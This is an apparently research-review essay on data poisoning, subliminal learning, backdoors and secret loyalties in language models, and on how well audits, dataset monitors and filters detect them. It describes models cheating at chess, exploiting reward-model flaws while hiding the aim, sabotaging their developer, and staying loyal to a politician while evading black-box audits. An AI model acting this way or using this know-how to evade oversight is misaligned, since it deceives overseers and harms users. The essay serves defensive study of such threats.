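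In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed which animal a model named as its favourite by choosing which random numbers counted in training. They used no biased teacher. The list of documents would be identical with or without that choice, so a complete declaration has to state which parts of each document the model learned from.

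### Signals outside the text

Most of these students learned from text that a reviewer could at least store and examine. In another common form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Tang and colleagues had the student write the text, while the teacher supplied only those probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although a filter had excluded text that mentioned animals.

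A list of the training text would contain nothing that the teacher wrote, but the teacher's probabilities were partly readable. The teacher ranked words related to its favourite animal among the ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the team excluded animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply. A builder that declared the probabilities along with the text would therefore give a reviewer a fair chance of noticing this preference.

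### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Preferring a particular animal is very different from having a goal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested traits that are harder to learn, using Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion parameters. All the students were trained with LoRA, and the teacher and student shared the same base model in every successful case.

A teacher model was first trained to count letters in lists of words. A student model trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved its counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. The student could also sometimes count beyond the range the teacher had practised. The best single steering vector could not do this, so Blank and colleagues' explanation probably doesn't cover every case. A student from a different model family learned nothing.

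A backdoor also passed from teacher to student through number sequences. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on other prompts. The sequences contained neither names nor French, so searching them for the cue would find nothing.

These students learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 sequences. When students learned from the numbers alone, the backdoor needed 4.5 million sequences, peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

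The trait closest to a goal was a tendency to cheat at chess. The test pits a model against a strong chess program that it can beat only by tampering with the game. Student models trained on a cheating teacher's probabilities for number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that didn't cheat. This is stronger evidence than a one-word answer about animals, because the tendency had to persist through a long task with many separate decisions. However, the result covers only one kind of cheating in one game, and the original model already tried it occasionally.

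### How this differs from steganography

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks innocent, such as an instruction spelled out by the first word of each line of a letter. The sender chooses the message and the code, and a recipient who knows the code can read it. In ordinary subliminal learning, nobody designs a code. The teacher model's numbers carry traces of its trait whether or not anyone wants them to, and the student model doesn't decode anything, because training moves its weights towards the teacher's.

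Steganography hides a specific message, so an investigator who found a code would have evidence of intent. A subliminal trait, however, may have got into the data by accident, without the builder's knowledge.

The encoding can also be deliberate. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) altered less than 0.005% of a training set so that models learned a secret response that appears nowhere in the set. A dataset's owner could use this method to prove that someone had trained on it.

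### How strong a channel it is for goals

There is good evidence that simple preferences can pass through meaningless data, but much less evidence that anything resembling a goal can. Nobody has yet shown this kind of transfer for a secret loyalty, or for any other aim that a model pursues by different means in different situations. Dubiński and colleagues chose their tasks as stand-ins for such aims because the aims themselves are hard to produce and measure reliably. They say their results prove that the transfer is possible, but don't establish how much it matters in commercial training.

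The channel is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait, such as one for a different colour, more strongly than the teacher's own. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to a particular thing, whether their teacher loved or hated it. Their written answers did reflect the difference, naming crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. Passing on an aim such as favouring one company without being noticed requires far more detail than passing on a favourite colour.

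But weak transfer is easy to miss. In one of Feng's runs, the model's probability of saying "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps before the word began to appear in its answers. An auditor who can see the probabilities would detect such a preference well before one who can only ask questions.

For now, accidental inheritance seems the more plausible route for a serious flaw: a model that has the flaw writes training data for its successor. People wrote Halden's 10,000 reviews, so there is no teacher model. That would change if the company had a model paraphrase the reviews first, because Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning in paraphrased text. A reviewer would then need to know which model did the paraphrasing and what it had been trained to prefer.

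## An experiment that trained loyalty to one politician

Of the published experiments, those on secret loyalties come closest to training a goal that serves somebody. The experiments with owls, letter counting and cheating at chess are further from it. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call a model secretly loyal if it serves one actor, its principal, and nobody has told the people who operate, audit or use it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of that paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

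Halden's assistant therefore has a mild secret loyalty to Halden only if the staff slanted the reviews on purpose, which cannot be determined from the dataset or the weights.

### From a fixed trigger towards a goal

Kwon and colleagues sort loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from loyalties that activate only on one narrow trigger, chosen in advance, to those where the model assesses every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth ranges from one pre-specified action to whatever the model judges would help. An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both dimensions. Halden's assistant would be fairly broad in activation, since any question about gloves can bring out the bias, but narrow in action, because it only recommends products.

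A loyalty that is broad on both dimensions is much more like a biased goal than like a trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* illustrates the difference with Neural Cleanse, a method for finding backdoors in classifiers. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an input that produces that answer. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor, because a planted trigger works as a shortcut to its answer. A loyal model may have no such shortcut, because no fixed feature of the input leads to a fixed response.

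The boundary between goal-directed reasoning and learned association isn't sharp, though. According to a footnote in the same essay, a model could write out a goal as text and then act on what it wrote, and it would be hard to say which of the two that was.

The essay also predicts that training a loyalty takes more data than training a simple backdoor, because the model has to learn who the principal is, what helps that principal, and how to apply this in new situations. If that is right, a reviewer with the whole dataset has more to find, though the essay gives no figure for how much more data a loyalty needs.

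### What the models learned

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be loyal to one real politician. The models were meant to encourage harmful action if a user showed extreme tendencies and wanted to act on them in the politician's favour, and to behave like normal assistants with everyone else.

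They call this a narrow secret loyalty, and in their online write-up they place it between a backdoor and a full loyalty. The model has to recognise an attitude and whom it favours, which is more flexible than spotting a phrase. But the builder decided beforehand what the model would do, so the experiment covers only part of the first dimension and hardly any of the second. It is a step towards a planted goal but does not demonstrate one.

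On new conversations resembling the training data, the models at all three sizes showed the trained behaviour about 70% of the time when they were meant to. Across these three models and three more that Lamerton and Roger trained on diluted data, at most one test conversation in total triggered the behaviour for a different politician.

Another AI model judged whether the behaviour had appeared. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false alarms, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower than reported.

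A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters and less selective training, behaved differently. It activated in 77% of the intended cases, but also in 39% of conversations with users whose extreme views were directed against the politician, and in 19% of conversations about other politicians. (Correcting for the judge's errors would lower the last figure to about 13%.) Among the other politicians, it activated most often for those who resembled the intended one, though the counts for each were small. The model had learned loyalty to a type of politician, so an auditor who found that behaviour could easily name the wrong principal.

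### 900 examples against 60,000

Lamerton and Roger used the same LoRA set-up to train an ordinary backdoor, a fixed response to a fixed cue, into the 7-billion-parameter model to see how much harder the loyalty was to train. The backdoor's success rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. The loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, roughly 67 times as many, to reach a success rate of 70% to 77%.

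The researchers attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, which seems the most likely explanation because the training method was the same. The essay's prediction holds, at least for this pair of behaviours, and the caution about applying Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents to a planted goal is warranted.

The file that worked held 60,000 conversations, but the comparison doesn't establish that a smaller or better file would have failed. Some of those conversations were there to keep the model's behaviour normal elsewhere, so fewer than 60,000 taught the loyalty itself. The fixed backdoor also needed more data to respond only to its cue than to respond to the cue reliably. At around 1,024 examples, the model still gave the backdoor's response to 21% of inputs without the cue, and that rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples.

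Other loyalties have been trained with fewer examples. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter model a subtle lean towards one state's geopolitical interests with 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary chats. They gave another copy the same lean with 40,000 synthetic documents. The behaviour was milder and the model larger, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but clearly not every loyalty requires 60,000 conversations.

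Lamerton and Roger then mixed their poisoned data into WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, so that it made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the mix. The loyalty survived each time, with activation rates of 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%. Each model had 200 test conversations, so each rate is uncertain by about plus or minus 7 percentage points, and the differences may be noise. The diluted models almost never activated on the wrong condition (at most 1.5% of tests). The lowest share still worked, so the experiment doesn't show at what share the effect would disappear.

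These results all come from one scenario, one family of models and one training method, supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has tested whether pretraining text could produce the same loyalty, or how the amount of data needed would change for a much larger model.

### Five levels of auditor knowledge

The audits were entirely black-box. Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of information and tried five fixed techniques at each, such as asking the model directly, supplying the beginning of its answer, or letting it write both sides of a conversation. They made 30 attempts per technique, or 150 per model at each level. An attempt counted as a detection only if it revealed the correct politician, condition and behaviour.

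| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, less selective | 32B | Three diluted 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, plus the name of the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 0% to 0.7% |
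| Both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 0.7% to 4.0% |

Over the first three levels, that is no detections in 3,150 attempts. Knowing the condition was no help without the name.

Even the low rates at the fourth level could be useful in practice. A rate of 3.3% means five hits in 150 attempts, and one real confession is enough to start an investigation. But a real confession would be hard to recognise, because models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden loyalties they don't have. Lamerton and Roger could discard the inventions because they knew the right answer, whereas a real auditor would have many confessions naming various principals, without knowing which were true.

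The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds long conversations with a model and scores what it finds. At the first four levels, the trained models' scores were largely indistinguishable from those of the untrained originals. The scores differed clearly only when the researchers gave Petri both the principal and the condition.

Even then, the loyalty was less dependable than the 70% figure suggests. People who read Petri's conversations at the highest level found the behaviour in 40% of those with the smallest and largest models and 50% of those with the 7-billion-parameter model. Two of the three diluted models never showed it in 20 conversations, and the third showed it three times. Lamerton and Roger conclude that their training produced a behaviour closely tied to conversations like those in the dataset, and that a builder with better data could probably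 do more.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model without loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations at the highest level, more than the version trained to be loyal. Small models often go along with an extreme request no matter who benefits. Before concluding that a model is loyal, an auditor therefore has to compare how it responds to requests that benefit the suspected principal and requests that benefit others, and compare the model with a clean one.

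Such a comparison can work. In a separate test that supplied both facts, the fixed techniques exposed the 7-billion-parameter model's behaviour in 18% of attempts with the right politician and in 4% to 8% with four others. But an auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition has to try every pairing. Testing 50 possible principals and 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations, not counting any with a clean model.

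A commercial case would often be easier to audit, because anyone auditing Halden's assistant would start with Halden as the suspected principal and medical supplies as the subject. They would still have to distinguish a small preference from ordinary variation in the model's recommendations. This experiment didn't test that, because the behaviour it studied was violent and unmistakable.

Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, which examine a model's internals. They suggest these may do better, since researchers at Anthropic had already used simple measurements of internal activity to detect sleeper agents. In *LoyalLens*, a small software project, 2vane reports perfectly separating a loyal model from a clean one of the same family, but the method relied on a clean counterpart trained on nearly identical data, and a reviewer of a finished product would seldom have such a model.

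### What a monitor found in the data

In dataset monitoring, a person or a model reads training examples and rates how suspicious each one is. Lamerton and Roger used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and asked it only to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5. They gave it no hint about politics or loyalty, so it had even less information than the auditors at the first level.

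| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | 95% interval for the poisoned proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36% to 92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23% to 88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6% to 79% |

The proportion appears to fall as the data gets more diluted, but this trend is uncertain because the counts are tiny and the intervals overlap almost completely. If the monitor had scored a single conversation in the last row differently, the result could have been none out of two. There is still good reason to expect a fall, since more diluted data contains fewer poisoned conversations for the same number of false alarms.

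The table also leaves out how many poisoned conversations the monitor rated below 5. The online write-up gives the number of conversations the monitor read from each mixture as 100 in one place and 200 in another. At a share of 12.5%, about 12 or 25 of them would be poisoned, and five got the top rating. So the monitor probably rated most of the poisoned conversations below 5, though it may have given some of them a 4.

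Dilution doesn't hinder a reviewer much, because even at the lowest share a person had to read only three conversations to find the poisoned one. The other two were ordinary chats with explicit content, which a reader could dismiss quickly. The poisoned conversation was so blatant that it had no innocent explanation in a fine-tuning set, and Lamerton and Roger think one such example should be enough to prompt a full investigation. Black-box questioning of the same diluted models had found nothing until the auditor knew whom to ask about.

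The monitor's success depended on the data being so blatant. A builder who expects a review has good reason to avoid such material, and Lamerton and Roger warn that harmless-looking data could defeat monitoring altogether. The monitor would presumably give all of Halden's reviews a 1. Nobody has yet trained this kind of loyalty using conversations that a monitor would pass, so it remains unknown whether that is possible.

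## Estimating how little data is enough, and what reading a sample would find

The experiments so far planted behaviours with between 50 examples and half a million documents. How much there is for a reviewer to find depends on which figure applies to a planted goal. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number and the share of poisoned examples separately. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

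| Study | Behaviour | Training stage | Parameters | Poisoned examples | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish on a cue | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 | 0.0035% to 0.00016% | Worked at every size; 100 failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German on a cue | Fine-tuning | Undisclosed (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 50 to 90 | 9% to under 0.1% | Over 80% |
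| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed reply to a fixed cue | Fine-tuning | 7 billion | 896 | — | 100% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Unrequested action on a cue | Fine-tuning | 4 billion | Usually 1,000 or more | No steady effect | At least 90% in successful runs |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command on a cue | Pretraining, then clean training | 4 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20% within 32 tries (one run) |
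| Hu and colleagues | The same | The same | 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% within 32 tries (one run) |
| Bowen and colleagues | Open political hostility, no cue | Fine-tuning | Undisclosed (GPT-4o) | Up to 100 | Up to 2% | Close to the maximum score |
| Betley and colleagues | Broad misalignment, no cue | Fine-tuning | Undisclosed (GPT-4o) | 6,000 | 100% | About 20% of answers |
| Lamerton and Roger | Loyalty to one politician | Fine-tuning | 1.5 to 32 billion | About 60,000 | About 65% | About 70% |
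| Lamerton and Roger | The same, diluted | Fine-tuning | 7 billion | About 48,000, counting repeats | 12.5% to 3.125% | 55.5% to 64.5% |

The last column measures something different in almost every study, so ranking the rows by success rate would mean little.

### Number or share

For behaviour tied to a cue, the number of examples seems to matter most, as both Souly and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues found. The loyalty experiment fits too. When Lamerton and Roger diluted their data, they held the number of times the model saw a poisoned conversation at about 48,000 and only added ordinary chats, which made little difference to the loyalty. (For the same reason, the diluted runs give no information about how the loyalty would fare with fewer conversations.)

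Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* that the poisoned share of the training data mattered in their setting, rather than the number of poisoned samples. They add that nobody can yet predict the minimum amount of poisoned data needed for a given objective.

A commenter on their post suggested what is probably a large part of the explanation. Ordinary documents don't contain the cue, so they don't train the model to unlearn what it means, and a developer can add billions of them without weakening the backdoor. But ordinary documents do counteract a broad change of attitude, so adding more of them can weaken it.

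As a crude model, suppose that k planted examples and c ordinary ones deal with the same kind of prompt, and that the trained model gives the planted response in the proportion

$$\frac{k}{k + c}$$

Nobody else uses the cue, so c is zero and the ratio is 1 however large the dataset is, provided k is big enough for the model to learn anything. For questions about gloves, c grows with every balanced text about gloves.

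Real networks don't average this neatly, but the ratio helps explain a surprising result. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, 100 hostile answers about Joe Biden in 5,000 examples were enough to create a political bias, even though the bias had no cue. The other 4,900 examples were passages from books, which presumably said very little about Biden, so almost nothing in the data counteracted the hostile answers. Similarly, in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning test on harmful requests, the number of examples showing a normal refusal always equalled the number of poisoned ones, and the hundredfold increase in data consisted of harmless instructions.

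Dubiński and colleagues found that the subject of a question can act as a cue for misaligned answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were harmful, and every harmful one was for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when questions mentioned fishing or the sea, up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

For a reviewer, the share of goal-biasing content within a subject may therefore matter more than its share of the whole dataset. If Halden's 10,000 reviews are nearly all that its fine-tuning data contains about gloves, even millions of documents on other subjects may make little difference.

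Overall percentages, by contrast, don't carry over well from one experiment to the next. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy and safety can both deteriorate badly once more than 10% to 25% of its fine-tuning data is incorrect. Yet in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the same model looked almost entirely safe on standard questions when the data mixture was 90% insecure code. The two studies used different kinds of flawed data and different tests, and neither figure is a general threshold.

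Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the dataset predicts the outcome in every setting. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which subliminal learning nearly stopped once a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher, so clean data can weaken an effect. But in the Clarke group's own experiments, adding clean data sometimes strengthened the effect, and poisoning the same share of the data could succeed in a large dataset and fail in a small one. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, no matter how much clean data they added.

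Damage to a model's general quality is a separate effect, and researchers measure it by share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models pretrained on partly corrupted text with clean ones and measured how much worse they predicted ordinary text. For a poisoned share ε, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

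Both C and a changed with model size and training time. Standard smooth theories give a = 2, so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter, but the measured exponent was not a whole number. One proposed explanation is that models learn much of what they know from rare examples. A law of this form has no threshold, and a tiny share does very little damage, so checking a model's general quality is a poor way to look for 250 documents.

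### Why there is no minimum for a goal

To find the minimum amount of data needed, researchers must test one amount that works and a smaller one that fails, keeping everything else the same. Souly and colleagues did this for training a model to output gibberish, but the 60,000 conversations used to train the loyalty give only an upper limit on the minimum. Testing several amounts can still leave the answer unclear. Hu and colleagues ran each amount once, and 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 0.8%, lower than the 1.4% from 2,500.

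There is also no known rule for estimating how much data one behaviour needs from how much another needed. The loyalty took about 67 times as many examples as the fixed reply, but that compares only two behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour would last as well if the model couldn't memorise it as a string of text.

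The amount of data needed to plant a goal may also depend on the model as much as on the goal. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a technique that produces a simple bias in a current model could produce scheming on the attacker's behalf in a more capable one. A more capable model could need fewer examples, because it may already know who the principal is and what would help them. Commercial post-training, which is far longer than any in these experiments, could raise the number. Nobody has measured either effect in a model of commercial size, so any figure for a frontier model is currently a guess.

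### The chance of meeting a planted document

While the number of planted documents may decide what the model learns, a reviewer who samples the dataset depends on their share. Suppose that k of a dataset's N documents are planted and the reviewer reads n at random. Each draw misses the planted ones with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance of meeting at least one is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{n} \approx 1 - e^{-nk/N}$$

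Souly and colleagues' largest training set had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if we assume 1,000 tokens per document. Of these, 250 were poisoned. Someone who read a random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one, and would have to read about 3.1 million to have a 95% chance.

| Planted share | Where it occurred | Chance after 100 documents | Chance after 10,000 | Documents for a 95% chance |
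|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | Gibberish, largest model | 0.01% | 1% | 3.1 million |
| 0.0005% | Harmful command, 2,500 documents | 0.05% | 5% | 600,000 |
| 0.1% | Harmful command, about 500,000 documents | 10% | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 3.125% | Loyalty, most diluted | 96% | Over 99.9% | 95 |

The assumed document length hardly affects how much text the reviewer must read. If documents were half as long, the reviewer would have to read twice as many, but the total would still be about 3.1 billion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the size of the dataset matters a great deal. With 250 planted documents in 100 trillion tokens, the reviewer would need to read about 1.2 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each.

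Reading 3.1 million documents at three minutes each would take one person about 78 working years. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, an AI model could read those documents for about $3,100 and the whole 260-billion-token dataset for about $260,000. A well-funded reviewer could therefore have a model read everything instead of a sample.

### Recognising a planted document

Meeting a planted document is no use unless the reader notices something wrong with it. If the reader recognises a fraction r of the planted documents, the chance of a find drops to

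$$P \approx 1 - e^{-rnk/N}$$

The results from Lamerton and Roger's monitor can be used to estimate r roughly. Across the three mixtures, the monitor should have read about 22 poisoned conversations, and it gave nine of them its top rating, so r is about 0.4. On the higher of the two reported sample sizes, it should have read about 44, which makes r about 0.2. If r is 0.4, someone reading 100 conversations from the most diluted mixture would have about a 71% chance of finding a poisoned one, rather than 96%, and would need to read about 240 for a 95% chance. That is still a small amount of reading, but the poisoned material in these mixtures was blatant.

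For documents with nothing visibly wrong, r is close to zero and more reading doesn't help. Wang and colleagues found a toxic persona feature inside GPT-4o that might pick up flawed material a reader would miss. It became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect, and they suggest using it to classify suspicious data. But 5% is a far larger share than 250 documents in 260 million, and Halden's reviews aren't incorrect.

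A slant like Halden's needs a different calculation, because the evidence is in the average. Suppose that 60% of the original 200,000 reviews favour Halden's products, against 65% of the 10,000 it kept. A reviewer who knew the 60% figure could read about 740 of the declared reviews, which would take a few days, and have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (at the usual 5% level). But the declared dataset doesn't include that figure.

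### How accurate a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to argue that even an extremely accurate filter would let through enough poison to matter. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker must submit a thousand times as much as has to get through. Getting 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each past the filter would therefore take about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the data. With a 99% filter, the attacker would need to submit about 29 million tokens.

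The document length of 1,150 tokens is wrong. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680. The wrong figure matches the sum of the midpoints of two length ranges in their description of the documents, one in characters and the other in tokens. With 1,680, the attacker needs 420 million tokens instead of 287 million, or 0.00042% of the data, and 42 million with the 99% filter. The error understates the tokens needed by about a third, which is trivial compared with the thousandfold effect of the filter. The number of documents needed is still 250,000 without the filter and 25,000 with it.

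Other assumptions matter far more. The calculation applies a result for gibberish to a model nearly 400 times the size of the largest one tested. It also assumes that the filter never removes clean text, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. If the filter discarded 1% of the clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

The calculation is about a developer trying to filter out an outsider's text, who has to catch nearly all of it, whereas a reviewer checking a builder's declared dataset needs to find only one planted document. If a filter scanned all 260 million documents and had a 1.2% chance of flagging each of the 250 planted ones, it would flag at least one about 95% of the time, and three on average. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, those three would be among some 26,000 ordinary documents, which would take a person about 1,300 hours to read. The 95%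 figure assumes that the filter's misses are independent. Documents written for the same purpose are probably similar, so a filter that misses one may well miss all 250.

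## Blind audits and data screening: what examiners found with and without the dataset

A reviewer who can't recognise a planted document by reading it may do better by examining the model and working back to the data. Researchers test this with blind audits, in which one group builds a model with a known flaw and another has to find the flaw without being told what it is. Some auditors had the training data and others did not, so the results roughly indicate how much a declared dataset helps an examiner.

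### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published the best-known blind audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers in place of human judges during reinforcement learning.

According to the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 invented flaws, such as a habit of giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide the aim when questioned.

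Four teams then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only message the model through the ordinary developer interface and did not find the objective despite a long effort. Marks told VentureBeat that audits like this took human teams a few days.

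Two of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features, and quickly found features related to flaws in reward models. The third team wasn't allowed to use sparse autoencoders. It wrote the opening words of a text made to look like the model's private notes, and the model's continuation revealed its objective.

The researchers later compared eight auditing techniques without blinding. Analysing the training data and analysing the autoencoder features worked best, but a keyword search of the data helped only if the searcher already knew what to look for.

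### How much the data added

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the teams' success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The game alone can't establish that, because the teams that had the data were also the only ones that had the model's weights.

Later tests on the same model help separate the two. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent could also play the game, and that interpretability tools and a search engine that finds training documents by meaning were key to winning. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a new tool without access to the training data. The tool uses one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow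 an accurate reconstruction.

| Auditor of the hidden-objective model | Training data | Access to the model | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human teams | Samples | Weights, sparse autoencoders | Yes |
| One human team | Samples | Weights, unrestricted sampling | Yes |
| One human team | None | Ordinary messages | No |
| AI agent, 2025 | Searchable | Messages, interpretability tools | 13% of runs |
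| Many such agents, findings pooled | Searchable | The same | 42% |
| AI auditor, 2026 | None | Other interpretability tools | Under 3% |
| AI auditor, 2026 | None | Natural language autoencoder | 12% to 15% |

The sixth row is the most informative. It shows that interpretability tools that had helped earlier auditors were nearly useless without the data. According to Anthropic, this is because the tools had worked by leading auditors to the documents that caused the behaviour. The last row shows that a better tool can partly make up for missing data, though its descriptions sometimes include invented details. The 2025 and 2026 auditors differed in other ways, so their percentages are only loosely comparable.

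The pooled result is low for the number of runs. Four runs would have been enough to reach 42% if they had failed independently and somebody had always recognised the right answer among them. Many runs probably failed in the same way, which fits the researchers' remark that agents fixated on their early guesses.

These findings are a good reason to give reviewers the dataset, but the dataset in this game was unusually helpful. It contained documents that plainly described the reward models' flaws, so an auditor who found them had most of the answer. A search of Halden's data for "gloves" would bring up the 10,000 reviews at once, but none of them would mention a plan to favour the company.

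### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model so that outsiders could study it. They started from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and used the same synthetic documents but simplified the later training. The new model also learned to exploit flaws that the later training had left out.

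The replicated model was less likely than the original to reveal the flaws. Marks and colleagues got the original to reveal information about them in 1.2% of samples by having it write the user's messages, and in 11.4% by having it continue a text about an assistant with odd habits. Both rates were close to zero for the replicated model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also reports that a simple method of drawing out an admission from the replicated model succeeded 0% of the time.

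Looking inside the model was more promising. One feature in a standard sparse autoencoder activated both when the model exploited many different flaws and when it read the documents about them. The autoencoder in the original game had been trained partly on those documents, but this one had never processed them, so the method doesn't always require the data. However, nobody ran a blind game with the replicated model. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might have overlooked it.

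### Audits that recovered the data from the model

A single model with one objective is a narrow basis for judging audit methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including the mild geopolitical loyalty mentioned earlier. An AI agent investigated each model without seeing the model's training data and could make ten guesses. Using only ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

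The best tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of text for the target model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. It reached 86.6% on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had received the milder of two kinds of concealment training, probably because continuing raw text brings out material similar to those documents.

Something similar happened with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A different tool, which also relied on a second model for its prompts, had this model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

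In both cases, the auditor was reconstructing a sample of the training data. A reviewer with a truthfully declared dataset already has the original, which is an advantage of attestation. This advantage is largest when the data shows the behaviour openly, as it did here.

Success also depended heavily on how the builders had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger concealment training. No tool there beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

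These rates don't include false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor examined answers from an ordinary Llama model and correctly concluded that it had no hidden quirk in only 49% of trials with one prompt and 53% with another. Suppose an auditor flags half of all clean models and 90% of flawed ones. If a reviewer initially puts the chance that a model is flawed at 5%, a flag raises it to only about 9%. In many of the false alarms, the auditor described a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model, so a reviewer should give much more weight to a specific finding that can be tested.

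### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to conceal the sabotage or evade audits. Two other models were benign.

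Petri, the automated auditor from the loyalty experiment, produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits, and got all of them right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall report. The benign models were also somewhat erratic, which hid the difference between them and the saboteurs. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

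The examiner missed some evidence that a later test revealed. Given the beginning of a sentence about its next deployment, one saboteur completed it with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. The training transcripts came from a model instructed to sabotage, but the team had removed those instructions before training. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of subliminal learning.

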